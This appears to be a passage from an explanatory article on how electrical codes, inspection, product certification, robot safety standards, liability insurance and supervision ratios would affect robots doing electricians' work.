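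### Codes, inspection and certified products

Most American states enforce some version of the National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules that a private association revises every three years. English electricians follow a similar standard, BS 7671. Both mostly cover the finished installation, such as how many wires may share a box and how cables must be fastened. An inspector checking a cable therefore has no reason under the code to ask whether a person or a robot fastened it.

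Some provisions would even suit a robot. The American code requires installers to tighten terminals to the torque marked on the equipment. Few electricians can prove afterwards that they did so at every terminal, while a robot could record the torque and photograph each one. Inspectors normally visit once before the walls are closed and once at the end, and they can't open every box, so these records could make their checks more thorough.

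Work on live circuits has much stronger protection. American workplace-safety rules require employers to switch off a circuit before anyone works on it, with narrow exceptions. Only "qualified persons", who are trained to recognise electrical hazards, may work on live parts. Tracing a fault often means taking measurements while the power is on, so this rule covers the task that is hardest for robots. Utilities can still use robots on live lines, because trained crews control or supervise them.

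Product certification leaves a large gap in electricians' protection from automation. Electrical equipment generally has to carry the mark of an approved testing laboratory, such as UL. The laboratory tests the design and occasionally visits the factory, but it doesn't require a licensed electrician to assemble the product. A factory robot could therefore wire control panels or make plug-together cables for a whole building without any change in the law. An electrician would connect them on site, and the inspector would check for the mark.

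### Safety near people

Robots on site also have to meet their own safety rules. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires whoever installs a robot to assess the risks of the particular job and place. The installer then has to keep people away from the robot, slow it down when they approach, or limit how hard it can press against them. This suits a factory cell that stays the same for years, but a building site changes daily, so somebody would have to repeat much of the assessment.

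Walking robots are harder to make safe. An emergency stop cuts a robot's power, which makes a fixed arm harmless but makes a humanoid fall over. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres from the floor releases about 530 joules when it falls, more than 13 times as much as a 2-kilogram drill dropped from 2 metres. Brooks expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate standard for robots that need power to stay upright. In the meantime, robots on wheels or tracks are easier to introduce on building sites, but staircases in old houses remain an obstacle for them.

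### Who pays after a fire

The contractor is usually liable to the customer for a faulty installation, whatever tools the crew used. Texas requires electrical contractors to have liability insurance to get a license. If a robot makes a bad joint, the contractor or its insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which is easier if the law treats software as a product. A new European Union directive treats it that way for products sold from 9 December 2026.

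Insurers could slow the spread of robots more than licensing boards do, because rare failures cost so much. Suppose a fire costs $300,000 and a robot causes one for every 100,000 sockets it fits. Insuring against those fires would cost $3 a socket, or 40% of the $7.50 that ten minutes of an electrician's time costs. An insurer with no record of robots' failures would probably charge more than that or refuse to insure them. Electricians cause fires too, but insurers can use decades of claims to set their premiums. Robots could build up a similar record quickly in new flats, where each robot would fit many sockets a day.

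### One electrician, several machines

Regulators could limit how many robots one electrician supervises, which largely determines whether the robots save labour. Washington limits each electrician to one trainee, but that rule applies to people. If regulators treat a robot as a tool, an electrician could run as many as the work allows. If they treat it as a trainee, each electrician could supervise only one, and it would have to work faster than a person to justify having someone watch it full-time. This choice would affect jobs far more than a rule that an electrician must be present.

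Neither state sets a number of robots per electrician. The nearest proposals come from other industries. In 2023 the California legislature passed a union-backed bill requiring a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Electricians' unions could ask for something similar. Contractors might prefer one supervisor for a floor full of machines, as the JLG executive imagines for drywall.

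SemiAnalysis reports that one factory technician already typically looks after 12 to 20 industrial robots, but these repeat fixed movements in fenced cells and usually stop when the technicians go to lunch. Waymo's cars are a better guide to what happens when autonomous machines need advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that remote staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

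The same thing could happen to an electrician with ten robots. If each robot needed help 5% of the time and their problems were unrelated, two or more would need help at once about 9% of the time, which is manageable. But if the builder changed the type of socket box overnight, all ten could stop together. The number of robots one electrician can safely supervise therefore depends on both how often they need help and how likely they are to have the same problem at once.

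### What the rules protect

Licensing and safety rules give the strongest protection to testing, work on live circuits and the final sign-off. In states such as Washington, they also protect paid repairs in private homes, because a customer can't legally hire an unlicensed person to do them, even one guided by smart glasses. The rules give much less protection to pulling cable and fitting sockets under an electrician's supervision, and almost none to marking floors, drilling, carrying materials or assembling parts in a factory.

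Licensing rules may protect only a small part of an electrician's work. Suppose that in the flat whose 40 sockets take 6 hours 40 minutes to fit, testing the circuits and filling in the certificate takes another hour. A rule that only a licensed person may test and sign would then protect about 13% of the working time. If robots did the rest, the contractor would still need an electrician in every building, but one electrician could cover many more flats.

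Rules can also change, sometimes quickly. In 2021 Montana went from requiring two qualified workers for each apprentice to allowing two apprentices for each qualified worker, quadrupling the number of apprentices allowed. Contractors short of staff could press for similarly loose rules for robots. A fatal fire traced to a robot's wiring would push legislators toward stricter rules. Changes to the wiring code take longer, because new editions appear every three years and some states adopt them years late. That delay would hold back unfamiliar wiring products, but it wouldn't stop a robot from installing ordinary cable by the usual methods.
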